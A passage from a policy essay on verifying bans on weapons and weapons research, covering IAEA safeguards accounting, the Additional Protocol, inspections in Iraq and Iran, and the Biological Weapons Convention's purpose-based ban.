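The IAEA now uses the methods that the consultants doubted in their 1946 report, according to a history of the report by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. It also does so cheaply. In 2024 the Agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 facilities, on a regular safeguards budget of a little over €150 million a year. It has roughly 300 inspectors worldwide, about as many as the consultants expected to need at one enrichment plant. It can work with so little money and staff partly because governments and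 plant operators do most of the bookkeeping, and partly because instruments now do much of the monitoring.

### From the first declaration to the Board

Suppose a country with a comprehensive agreement builds a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. Safeguards would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sends the Agency a report of all its nuclear material and the design of the plant. Afterwards it reports every change, such as a delivery of spent fuel.
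2. Inspectors compare the building with the design and look for anything that is missing from the drawings, such as an extra pipe. They also divide the plant into areas and choose points where they can measure whatever enters or leaves each one.
3. The operator weighs and analyses the material and keeps the accounts. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements with their own instruments and send small samples to a laboratory.
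4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can rely on the last measurement of what is inside.
5. Inspectors come back, audit the records and check the seals and recordings. On routine visits they can enter only agreed "strategic points". If the Agency considers the information it has inadequate, it can request a special inspection at other places.
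6. The director general reports the findings to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, it may report the country to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA wants its inspectors to be able to detect the loss of one significant quantity by a set deadline. This deadline, called the "timeliness goal," depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

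| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These targets are less strict than they look. The Agency estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, much less time than the one-month goal allows. The 8 kg figure allows for manufacturing losses and is not the minimum needed for a bomb, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

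### What the arithmetic can detect

At least once a year the operator stops or clears the plant as far as possible and measures everything in it. The accounts should then balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose the reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. Over the year, 8,000 kg arrives in spent fuel and 7,900 kg leaves as product and waste. At the end, the operator measures 570 kg in the plant. That leaves 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 570 = 30 kg unaccounted for, nearly four significant quantities.

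A gap of 30 kg is quite ordinary and does not mean that anyone has stolen plutonium. Nobody can measure plutonium perfectly while it is dissolved in acid, stuck inside pipes or mixed with waste. If the measurements have an uncertainty of 1 percent, roughly what the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant, the uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even a gap of zero would not rule out theft, because a measurement error could hide the missing material.

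If we treat the 80 kg as a standard deviation and inspectors want a false alarm in no more than one year in twenty, they would have to ignore any gap smaller than about 130 kg (1.65 times 80). A theft would have to be about twice that size, some 260 kg, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm. That is enough for more than thirty bombs. Stealing a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

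The example is realistic, since Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai had a cumulative plutonium shortfall of about 200 kg over 25 years. Officials later attributed most of it to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the spent fuel, which left about 60 kg unexplained. Nobody produced evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

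An operator can improve the odds of detecting a theft by balancing the accounts more often. Our plant would handle about 670 kg in a month, and a 1 percent error on that is under 7 kg, less than a significant quantity. Monthly balances make a sudden large theft much easier to notice. They help less against someone who takes 2 kg every month, and how much they help depends on the kind of error. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total for the year is about 23 kg (6.7 times the square root of 12). If a badly calibrated scale causes the same error every month, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

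Inspectors supplement the equation with other checks, and at most sites they hardly need it. A power reactor's fuel is held in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them (AI chips are also countable). A spent assembly from a common type of reactor contains around 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so two would contain a significant quantity, but a missing assembly would leave an empty slot. Measurement is mainly a problem at the few plants that handle large amounts of loose powder, gas or liquid.

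Other measures matter more at those plants. To steal plutonium, someone would have to get it out of the building past cameras and radiation detectors, without the loss showing up in the recorded liquid level of any tank. Inspectors can be present whenever a large plant is running, and they compare samples with the operator's reports. These measures probably make up for much of the weakness in the accounts, although a camera's reliability can't be given as a simple error figure the way a scale's can.

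### Looking beyond the accounts

A country could keep perfect accounts at its declared plants and build a secret one elsewhere. Inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had been running a hidden programme while the Agency was checking its declared material. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general at the time, later compared the old approach to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light was better there.

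The main remedy was the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state can choose to sign a protocol in addition to its existing agreement. If it does, it must report more, including its uranium mines, the uses of every building on a nuclear site, workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, and exports of sensitive equipment. It must also let inspectors into more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already visiting.

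Wider access is especially useful together with environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium that may be only a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle shows whether the uranium is enriched and how highly. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult. Inspectors already take these samples at declared facilities under comprehensive agreements, and a protocol lets them do so at other locations too.

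In Iran, for example, the IAEA reported that inspectors used this kind of access in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. The particles showed that nuclear material had probably been there, but not what it had been used for. The Agency spent years asking Iran to explain them.

If a country has a protocol in force and the Agency finds no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared, the Agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may then inspect less. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a power reactor that inspectors could visit once a year instead of four times because they were satisfied that the country had no hidden plant to separate plutonium from its spent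 fuel.

Coverage is wide but uneven. In June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), on the Agency's safeguards report for 2025, says the Agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating the evidence for 63. In 2024, 15 countries with very little nuclear material still had an old arrangement that suspends most of the usual checks, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. It also could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities, where it had stopped verification when the June attacks began.

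### Research on the declaration form

The Additional Protocol deals with research more directly than any other part of the safeguards system. It requires a state to tell the Agency where it does research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, and to describe the work in general terms, even if the work involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle covers converting and enriching uranium, making fuel, building reactors, and reprocessing spent fuel and certain kinds of waste. For example, a state would have to declare a government laboratory that has no nuclear material but spins empty centrifuge rotors to see whether they break.

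A state must report work that it funds, authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. For private work, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes.

Like export controls, the protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". It also excludes work on subjects such as medical isotopes and environmental effects. The protocol does not define "theoretical" or "basic", so a government could try to hide an early project by describing it that way.

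A larger gap is that the definition lists stages of the fuel cycle but does not mention weapons design, so a state need not declare calculations or explosive tests for a bomb unless they also fall under one of the listed stages. The protocol therefore covers research on producing bomb material much better than research on the bomb itself.

These provisions require states to disclose research but do not restrict it. A state that declares its centrifuge research may continue it, and the Agency has no power to approve or refuse a project. The Agency may ask to visit a declared laboratory to resolve a question or an inconsistency, but the protocol forbids it from mechanically checking every entry in a declaration.

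Disclosure still helps inspectors. If they find a centrifuge laboratory that a state should have declared but didn't, they can establish a breach without proving what the laboratory was for. This is a weaker version of the consultants' 1946 idea, under which an unauthorised mine would have been a violation whatever the uranium was for. It is weaker because a government can make its laboratory legal under the protocol simply by reporting it. This suits states that want to keep doing the research, and is probably a large part of why so many of them agreed.

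### May the Agency look for what nobody declared?

States have argued over whether the IAEA may search for undeclared material in countries that have a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The IAEA mostly didn't do so in the first twenty years of comprehensive safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, its Board and the General Conference of all members repeatedly affirmed that it should verify that declarations were complete as well as correct.

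The dispute returned in 2012, when Russia challenged the Agency's "state-level concept", under which analysts plan inspections using everything they know about a country, instead of applying much the same routine at every plant of a given type. Russia and some other governments feared that Agency staff would make political and subjective judgements about which countries deserved attention, and they objected that member states had never approved the approach.

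Some critics went further and denied that the basic agreement let the Agency look for undeclared activities. They argued that safeguards rest on consent, and that states had consented to detailed limits on routine inspections. The Agency had also worked almost entirely from declarations for two decades, which suggested to them that governments had understood the agreement that way. They questioned why anyone needed to negotiate an Additional Protocol if the Agency could already search for hidden material. Some also dismissed the decisions of the early 1990s because they concerned particular countries, or because the Board had only accepted a chairman's summary without a formal vote.

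Laura Rockwood, who spent 28 years in the IAEA's legal office, answered these arguments for the Arms Control Association in 2014. The standard agreement gives the Agency both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. During the negotiations of 1970 and 1971, the drafters rejected one country's proposal to limit inspection to material that the state had reported. Comprehensive agreements are substantively identical, so a decision about North Korea's agreement has implications for all the others. The Board had used chairman's summaries even to handle findings that countries had broken their agreements.

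She says the protocol exists because the basic agreement gave the Agency a duty but few tools to carry it out. The main tool is the special inspection, which is slow and confrontational. When the Agency formally demanded access to two sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused, and the Board could only report the refusal to the Security Council. A protocol makes access to more places a regular procedure, so a request no longer amounts to an accusation.

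Critics have also objected that inspectors cannot prove a country has no hidden nuclear activities, and Blix conceded in the 1990s that no system could give absolute assurance of this. But inspectors can search for signs of such activities and become more confident if they find none. They did this in Iraq in 2003, when the IAEA correctly concluded that the country had probably not revived its nuclear programme. A narrower objection is that the Agency should follow up evidence of hidden work but not go looking for it. That would leave it dependent on luck or on other governments' intelligence, which would be unlikely to make its judgements less political.

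Rockwood was defending a system she had helped build, but her legal argument is stronger than her critics', because the word "all" and the rejected amendment are both hard to reconcile with their reading. The critics are more persuasive about fairness. An inspectorate that plans its work around everything it knows about a country will treat countries differently, and some of its information may come from those countries' rivals. In 2014 the Agency responded to some of these concerns by assuring members that the state-level concept would create no new rights or obligations.

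### Bomb work without nuclear material

The Agency's authority to investigate weapons work that has no link to nuclear material is much less clear. Under the NPT, safeguards exist to verify that a state is fulfilling its obligations under the treaty, "with a view to preventing diversion of nuclear energy". Supporters of a wide mandate can emphasize the obligations, which include the promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons. Critics can respond that the clause is about diversion, and that the standard safeguards agreement is narrower than the treaty because its "exclusive purpose" is to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

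Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, leaned towards the critics. He told the Board in 2006 that the Agency had only limited legal authority to pursue possible weapons work unless that work had some connection to nuclear material. The best reply is that work on bomb design is evidence about nuclear material. A government testing explosives for a plutonium core has presumably thought about where to get the plutonium, so inspectors have good reason to ask whether its declaration is complete.

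Both points can be right. Evidence of weapons work can justify a search for hidden material, but the work itself does not necessarily breach a safeguards agreement, even if it breaches the NPT. The Additional Protocol is consistent with this reading. It lets the Agency ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere, including an explosives laboratory with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors could wipe the benches for traces of uranium, but they would have no general right to read the calculations on the laboratory's computers. The Agency has needed Security Council backing or the government's cooperation to examine weapons research more directly, as it did in Iraq and later in Iran.

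## Bans on weapons research in Iraq and Iran

The winners of wars have imposed some of the broadest bans on weapons research. In April 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet commanders who governed occupied Germany signed Law No. 25, the Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946). It prohibited applied research on anything mainly military and on a list of other subjects, beginning with applied nuclear physics.

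The law also covered fundamental research, meaning exploratory work towards new knowledge, theories or laws of nature. It banned such research if it was mainly military in character, or if it needed installations whose size or unusual construction would make them valuable for military work. A German physicist could presumably still study nuclear theory on paper but not build a large reactor to test it.

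Only approved institutions could do research. Every four months they had to tell the local commander what problems they were studying, how the results might be used, who was in charge and where the money came from. They also had to register their technical staff and account for their equipment on request. Offenders faced prison, hard labour or, in serious cases, death. The Allies mostly tracked people, money and equipment, which are much easier to track than ideas.

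In 1949, when West Germany already had its own constitution, the occupying powers still reserved authority over scientific research related to disarmament, according to the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (1949).

American officials wanted similar rules for Japan. The State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23* (1946), a paper for discussion among the Allies, took its wording on fundamental research from the rules for Germany and applied it to atomic energy. It would also have banned all work on enriching uranium or making fissile material, except in "minute quantities" for basic research and teaching.

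These cases show that lawyers can write a ban on research and that an authority with enough power can police one. They are weak evidence of what an independent government would accept, because the occupiers ran the courts and had troops in the streets.

### What safeguards had missed in Iraq

Iraq is a harder test because it kept its own government after a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991. That year, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear programme that had been running for about a decade.

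After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reconstructed the history of Iraq's nuclear programme in *Nuclear*, a chapter of its 2004 report. In January 1982 Iraq's atomic energy commission set up an office of no more than several hundred staff to research uranium enrichment. By late 1987 Iraq was building a large plant at Tarmiya that would use powerful magnets to separate uranium isotopes. In 1988 German engineers brought centrifuge designs to Baghdad, and construction began on a weapons complex at Al Atheer.

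By early 1991 Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed several thousand people, but it had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium and had one centrifuge running on a test stand. An inspector looking for the loss of a significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, would have found nothing.

Baute writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq did most of its secret nuclear work close to the inspectors, in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre where it also kept its declared reactor fuel. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames governments as well as the Agency for failing to detect this work, since they had all assumed that NPT members would keep their promises and had asked inspectors only to check declarations.

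After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to enrich some of the declared fuel further, which might have yielded enough for one weapon. The programme never reached that point, and the IAEA later confirmed that nobody had diverted any of the fuel.

### From bomb design to radiation physics

The ceasefire terms in UN Security Council *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, went well beyond accounting for nuclear material. Iraq had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, the material for them, their components, or "any research, development, support or manufacturing facilities" related to these. It had 15 days to declare any of these it already had. It also had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and the related research facilities.

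Read strictly, this sentence bans research facilities and not research, so a physicist working at home might not have broken it. The IAEA's monitoring plan, which the Council approved that October, removed this doubt by prohibiting "research and development" on producing nuclear weapons, enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and several related activities. A separate entry for weaponization covers "the research, development, manufacturing and testing required to make nuclear explosives". Gsponer, Hurni and Klement (1997) reprint the plan's definitions in *UN Security Council resolutions 687, 707 and 715 and their implications*.

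Iraq spent the first months hiding what it could, and in August the Council responded with the much harsher *Resolution 707* (1991). Iraq now had to halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The plan spelled out the difference between the two resolutions:

| Activity | Under Resolution 687 | Under Resolution 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on bomb design | Banned | Banned |
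| Research on enriching uranium | Banned | Banned |
| Running a research reactor on low-enriched uranium | Allowed | Banned |
| Fusion experiments and particle accelerators | Allowed | Banned |
| Research on radiation and the properties of isotopes | Allowed | Banned, except for medicine, farming and industry |
| Using isotopes in medicine, farming and industry | Allowed | Allowed |

Export controls and the Additional Protocol exempt basic science, but Resolution 707 banned much of it in Iraq. Studying how an isotope behaves could be illegal there even if the researcher had no practical aim.

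Gsponer and colleagues regard Resolution 707's ban on research in Iraq as a precedent for all countries. They argue that the Council was enforcing Iraq's obligations under the NPT, so its list of dangerous research also shows what the treaty requires of other parties. They acknowledge the objection that fifteen governments on the Council cannot make law for the rest of the world while dealing with one offender. The objection seems stronger than their reply. The ban looks more like a penalty than an interpretation of the treaty, because it covered much of the peaceful research that the NPT protects and was to last only until Iraq had complied.

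Gsponer and colleagues also mention a better precedent, the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Article 3 explicitly prohibits research on nuclear explosive devices by any means, anywhere. African governments negotiated the treaty themselves, without a military defeat or a Security Council order, which shows that states can lawfully ban research by agreement. As with the 2017 treaty, few of these governments had a weapons programme to give up.

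### Documents, scientists and shopping lists

The Council allowed 45 days to draw up a plan for dismantling the nuclear programme and another 45 to carry it out. The IAEA began with an Action Team of three professionals, who borrowed inspectors from elsewhere in the Agency and specialists from member states. Another new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles.

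Iraq's first declaration left out most of its nuclear programme. At the end of May 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general in charge of the programme, ordered his staff to collect the documents and equipment that would reveal breaches of the NPT. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the staff moved this material from place to place, and some laboratories reappeared in universities. Kamel also had a senior scientist keep at least one full set of the documents.

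Inspectors discovered the large equipment first. In June Iraqi officials refused to let them into some sites, but the inspectors soon found huge magnet parts for the enrichment plants. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) includes photographs of these parts. Iraq then admitted that the plants existed. Inspectors also took environmental samples, a method the IAEA later made part of ordinary safeguards.

Inspectors took longer to establish that Iraq had done research on the bomb itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq denied any such research until the seventh inspection, in mid-October 1991, when it acknowledged studies at Tuwaitha. FAS says Iraq also admitted that month that Al Atheer was where the weapon was to be designed and built, but Baute says Iraq denied the site's purpose until 1995. The inspectors had the site destroyed without waiting for a full admission.

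Inspectors got their best evidence on research by luck. Kamel fled the country in August 1995, and the government, expecting him to reveal what he knew, decided to disclose information first. Officials led inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family, where buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents, along with tonnes of metal. The IAEA reported that the papers covered every category of weapon. Iraq handed over many records on centrifuges and bomb design.

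Luck was only part of the explanation. By then the inspectors understood how Iraqi officials numbered and filed their reports, so they could tell which ones were missing and insist on seeing the originals. They also gained access to all the important scientists. Before August 1995 Iraq had usually offered one "spokesperson" for each technical subject, who could prepare answers in advance. With many witnesses, inspectors could compare their accounts with each other and with the documents. They looked for gaps in the history of Iraq's research much as they would look for gaps in a stock of plutonium.

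From August 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors permanently in Baghdad, which let them arrive at a site without warning. Their monitoring plan gave them the right to see any place, document or person they considered necessary. UNSCOM supplemented its visits with remote cameras and aircraft.

The last element was monitoring Iraq's purchases. Resolution 687 barred other countries from supplying Iraq with weapons-related equipment, and with technology, training and people to help with design or development. In March 1996 the Council approved a system for monitoring trade in dual-use goods, described in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). A joint office in New York collected notices of what other states sold to Iraq, and a team in Iraq could follow up. In 2002 the IAEA began reviewing every contract for exports to Iraq, looking for goods that a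 hidden programme would need. Baute found the contracts informative, but says that even combined with satellite images and intelligence, they could not show what was happening inside the country while inspectors were absent.

### How sure the inspectors were

By 1999 the IAEA had a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's nuclear programme, from the uranium supply to the experiments on weapon design, according to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). The Security Council ordered this review after the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The review found no sign that Iraq had a nuclear weapon, more than trivial amounts of weapons material, or the equipment to make such material.

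The remaining questions were mostly about knowledge. Some technical documents were still missing, the inspectors did not know how much help Iraq had received from abroad, and Iraq had not proved that it had abandoned the programme. According to the review, some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to show that a country has no "readily concealable objects or activities". Politicians had to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

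UNSCOM's work in Iraq gives some support to the materials thesis. Its inspectors had legal access to every laboratory in the country, but they were short of time and preferred to focus on things they could count. UNSCOM concentrated on a few priority questions, such as how many missiles, warheads and shells were unaccounted for, and Amorim records that it set weapons research aside. It had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles.

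Inspectors also did worse on biology, where there was less to count. Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995, and UNSCOM still did not accept Iraq's account of the programme in 1999. The IAEA succeeded with nuclear research in large part because that research had needed magnets, furnaces and buildings.

By 1999, Iraq had also failed to make the forbidden work a crime under its own law, as the monitoring plans required. An Iraqi scientist who refused to do weapons research could not have pointed to an Iraqi law against it.

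### What the searchers found after the war

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and told the Security Council the following March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After Saddam Hussein's government fell, the Iraq Survey Group had access that inspectors almost never get. It could search any building, read captured files and question scientists who no longer answered to him.

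It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. It also judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since then. The ban on research had apparently held for twelve years, including nearly four without inspectors.

The ban did not remove what the scientists already knew, and Saddam tried to preserve that knowledge. From about 1992 the government moved many of them to related jobs in military industry. It stopped them from leaving their posts or the country, and in the late 1990s it gave them large pay rises. Two scientists kept enrichment documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative, hoping the work would resume. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's expertise had decayed despite these efforts.

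Some questions remained unanswered even after the government fell. Iraqi engineers had been building a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric currents, and had tested a very fast switch for it. Such switches can also be used to set off a nuclear weapon, and one of the group's specialists thought this one probably broke the rules. The group found no sign that the switch was meant for a bomb. It also could not trace some missing drawings of moulds for explosive lenses, the shaped charges that compress a bomb's core, and looters had stripped one factory so thoroughly that nobody could tell what it had been for.

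The case for the ban rests on a judgement about many pieces of evidence, because the absence of research can't be measured the way plutonium can. The judgement is a good one, since the inspectors and the occupying power reached it separately, and the occupying power had strong reasons to want a different answer.

### What it cost

The Council had scheduled the work in days, but it took years. The IAEA finished destroying or removing the nuclear programme's material and equipment in early 1994, and inspections continued until the end of 1998. The team of three grew to more than 20 permanent professionals by December 2002. *Iraq Implements Its Previous Nuclear Programme*, which appears to give the Iraqi government's side, lists 40 IAEA teams with 634 inspectors and 560 inspections between May 1991 and December 1998. Staff turnover was also a problem, and so many people left at the end of 1993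 that only the team leader remained to provide continuity.

Twenty specialists and a stream of visiting inspectors were a small staff for a whole country, but the embargo used to coerce Iraq was a much heavier burden. Under Resolution 687, other countries could not buy Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The embargo harmed ordinary Iraqis so much that the Council set up a separate panel on their situation in 1999.

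Pressure from sanctions probably explains more of the result than the inspections do. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam's main aim from 1991 to 2003, apart from staying in power, was to get the sanctions lifted, and starting any forbidden programme would have put that at risk. The 1991 war had also wrecked most of the important nuclear sites. Without sanctions, an inspectorate with the same powers might have found just as much but had much less effect.

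However, sanctions alone did not make Iraq honest about its weapons programs. In October 1991, with the embargo fully in force, Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful, and it did not acknowledge its obligations under them until November 1993 (United Nations, 1994). It disclosed information mainly when inspectors already had part of it or when it feared that Kamel would reveal it.

Baute lists four things inspectors need: technical skill, political independence, support from governments, and cooperation from the inspected state. He was defending his own office, but the list is hard to fault. Iraq did not fully cooperate for years, and the sanctions were meant to make up for that.

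### Eight years of questions for Iran

Unlike Iraq, Iran had not lost a war, and the IAEA had no right to search its records. In August 2002 an exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not declared, and the IAEA began to investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the Agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to cooperate fully with the investigation and suspend enrichment, but Iran did not comply with most of these demands.

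In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for settling the outstanding questions, and Iran answered most of them. By June 2008 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, saw one major issue left, the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's program. The IAEA had documents suggesting that Iran had worked on a weapon. Iran disputed the authenticity of some of this evidence and denied working on a weapon.

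Iran also objected, as any government might, that disproving the allegations would require showing inspectors secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles. The IAEA proposed ways to show that the activities were not nuclear while protecting those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information. The two sides met ten more times between January 2012 and May 2013 without settling the matter.

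By May 2014 the inquiry had moved well beyond counting material. That month Iran agreed to explain five further matters. One was alleged research on high explosives. Another was studies and published papers on "neutron transport and associated modelling and calculations", and whether anyone had applied them to compressed materials.

Reactor designers routinely calculate how neutrons move through uranium, so a paper on the subject proves very little. The calculation was suspicious because it assumed the uranium was compressed, which a bomb designer needs to model and a reactor designer does not. The inspectors were trying to infer the calculation's purpose from that assumption. Iran provided information on four of the five matters.

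The inquiry ended as part of a nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. That month Iran also agreed with the IAEA on a "road map" for resolving the old questions. Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, sent the Board his final assessment on 2 December. On 15 December the Board noted that Iran had cooperated with the road map and closed its consideration of the issue. A month later the deal took effect and the earlier Security Council demands lapsed.

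Closing the file did not stop the Agency from examining the past again, but it did so only after inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi told the Board that these sites had been part of a "structured" nuclear programme in the early 2000s. UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* reports that he also accused Iran of trying to "sanitise" the locations.

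### Countable machines and uncountable sums

The 2015 deal limited Iran's research on new centrifuges, specifying which types it could work on, how many machines it could use and whether it could run them with uranium. Section T of the deal also barred a list of activities that help with designing a nuclear weapon, including computer simulation.

Centrifuge research involves a lot of physical activity that inspectors can observe. Workshops have to make the parts, technicians have to install the machines, and any machine that enriches uranium has to be connected to a supply of uranium gas. The IAEA could monitor this work with cameras, seals that reported electronically, and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. It had cameras at a centrifuge complex in Karaj, west of Tehran.

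These limits also slowed learning, although nobody could measure what the engineers learned. An engineer can test whether a rotor will break by spinning it empty, but needs uranium to test how well it enriches. Testing one machine does not show how dozens will behave when connected. The deal limited experiments, and therefore the knowledge that only experiments could supply, without requiring inspectors to judge what the engineers were thinking.

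Weapon simulation gives inspectors little to detect. It requires a computer, a program and someone who understands the physics, and the same computer may also be used for civilian work such as weather forecasting. Simulation uses no uranium, so it leaves no particles for inspectors to collect by swabbing surfaces.

In 2017 a dispute arose over whether anyone could verify Section T, the Iran nuclear deal's ban on weapons research. The experience in Iraq suggests that verification was possible in principle, since inspectors there learned a great deal about weapons research from documents and interviews. But they had a right to see every document and interview every scientist, and they still needed a defector. Under the deal, Iran applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors no general right to read what is on a government's computers.

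An unverified clause can still be useful if evidence turns up another way. The NPT does not make clear whether designing a bomb counts as "manufacture". Under Section T, however, a leaked file showing that Iran had simulated a nuclear explosion would have been evidence of a clear breach, and Iran could not have defended itself by saying it had built nothing.

Someone would still have had to decide whether the file was genuine. The deal's joint commission, made up of its members, did not rule on whether Iran was complying. According to the Congressional Research Service, each government decided that for itself. This matters more for an allegation about a computer program than for centrifuges, which the IAEA could count.

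### When the limits ended

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and announced the return of American sanctions. Until July 2019, the IAEA, the European Union and the other governments in the deal all reported that Iran was keeping to its terms, so Iranian evasion did not cause the research limits to fail.

Iran then began to exceed the limits openly, installing more centrifuges and doing research that the deal prohibited. It relied on paragraph 26 of the deal, which records Iran's position that new or restored sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". It also cited paragraph 36, which allowed the same step if a complaint to the joint commission went unresolved. France, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected this argument in 2020. The US government, however, accepted that the terms let Iran stop complying once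 American sanctions were back.

In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring as well. The cameras kept recording for a while, and the IAEA was to receive the footage if the deal was revived, but Iran has since stopped recording. The deal has now effectively ended. The three European governments triggered the return of the old Security Council demands in August 2025, and the IAEA has done almost no safeguards work in Iran since the attacks of February 2026.

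The European governments objected that the research broke the agreed limits and that the knowledge Iran was gaining could not be reversed. Iran could dismantle a centrifuge or ship uranium abroad, but its engineers would still know which designs worked. Iranian officials said in 2021 that they were willing to resume all their commitments, and Iran has always denied that it wants a weapon. Both sides could be right, since Iran could have returned to the old limits and still kept the knowledge those limits were meant to prevent it from gaining.

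Iraq's weapons expertise faded even though Saddam Hussein paid his scientists to stay and kept them in related work. But the decline took more than a decade, during which they apparently did no weapons research, and their enrichment programme had never got beyond a single working centrifuge. Iran's engineers have run whole halls of centrifuges for years and would presumably take much longer to forget what they know.

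## Biological and chemical weapons: bans defined by purpose

Most of the bans on Iraq and Iran listed the forbidden activities, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, defines its ban by purpose. In Article I, its parties, now about 190 states, promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in kinds or amounts not justified by disease prevention, defence or other peaceful uses. This rule, which lawyers call a general purpose criterion, bans every germ and toxin except those held for a permitted purpose.

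A vaccine institute may legally keep a flask of anthrax bacteria to check whether vaccinated animals survive infection. If the army takes over the institute and keeps the flask as seed stock for a weapon, the flask becomes illegal, although its contents haven't changed. The treaty sets no quantity threshold, but quantity helps to show the purpose, since a few grams would be plenty for most vaccine tests and nobody could explain a tonne that way.

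This wording does not go out of date, because it covers germs that nobody has discovered or made yet. Its weakness is that someone must judge a government's intentions, which the American consultants of 1946 thought inspectors could not do.

### The missing word

Article I covers development but not research, and the omission seems to have been deliberate. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned "research aimed at production" of forbidden agents. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971 had no research clause.

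On a narrow reading, a state may study how a germ could serve as a weapon, because the negotiators considered a research ban and dropped it. The state must stop before development, but the treaty does not define where development begins.

Supporters of a broader reading can point to the other verbs in Article I. A scientist who wants to make anthrax deadlier needs some anthrax, and if the aim is a weapon, acquiring or keeping even one flask is a breach, whatever the work is called. The parties endorsed part of this reading in 1991, when they declared that releasing pathogens in open-air experiments without a peaceful justification is inconsistent with Article I. They can also agree that the article covers something it does not mention. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, the parties affirmed in 1996 that using biological weapons would violate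 Article I.

The broader reading is convincing for experiments with live agents but much less so for work on paper or on a computer, which doesn't involve acquiring a culture. This difference matters more now than it did in 1972. In August 2026 the chair of the treaty's working group drew delegates' attention to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily reports published by CBW Events. A government that designed such a virus as a weapon but never made it would breach the treaty only if designing an agent counts as developing it.

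### Defence that looks like attack

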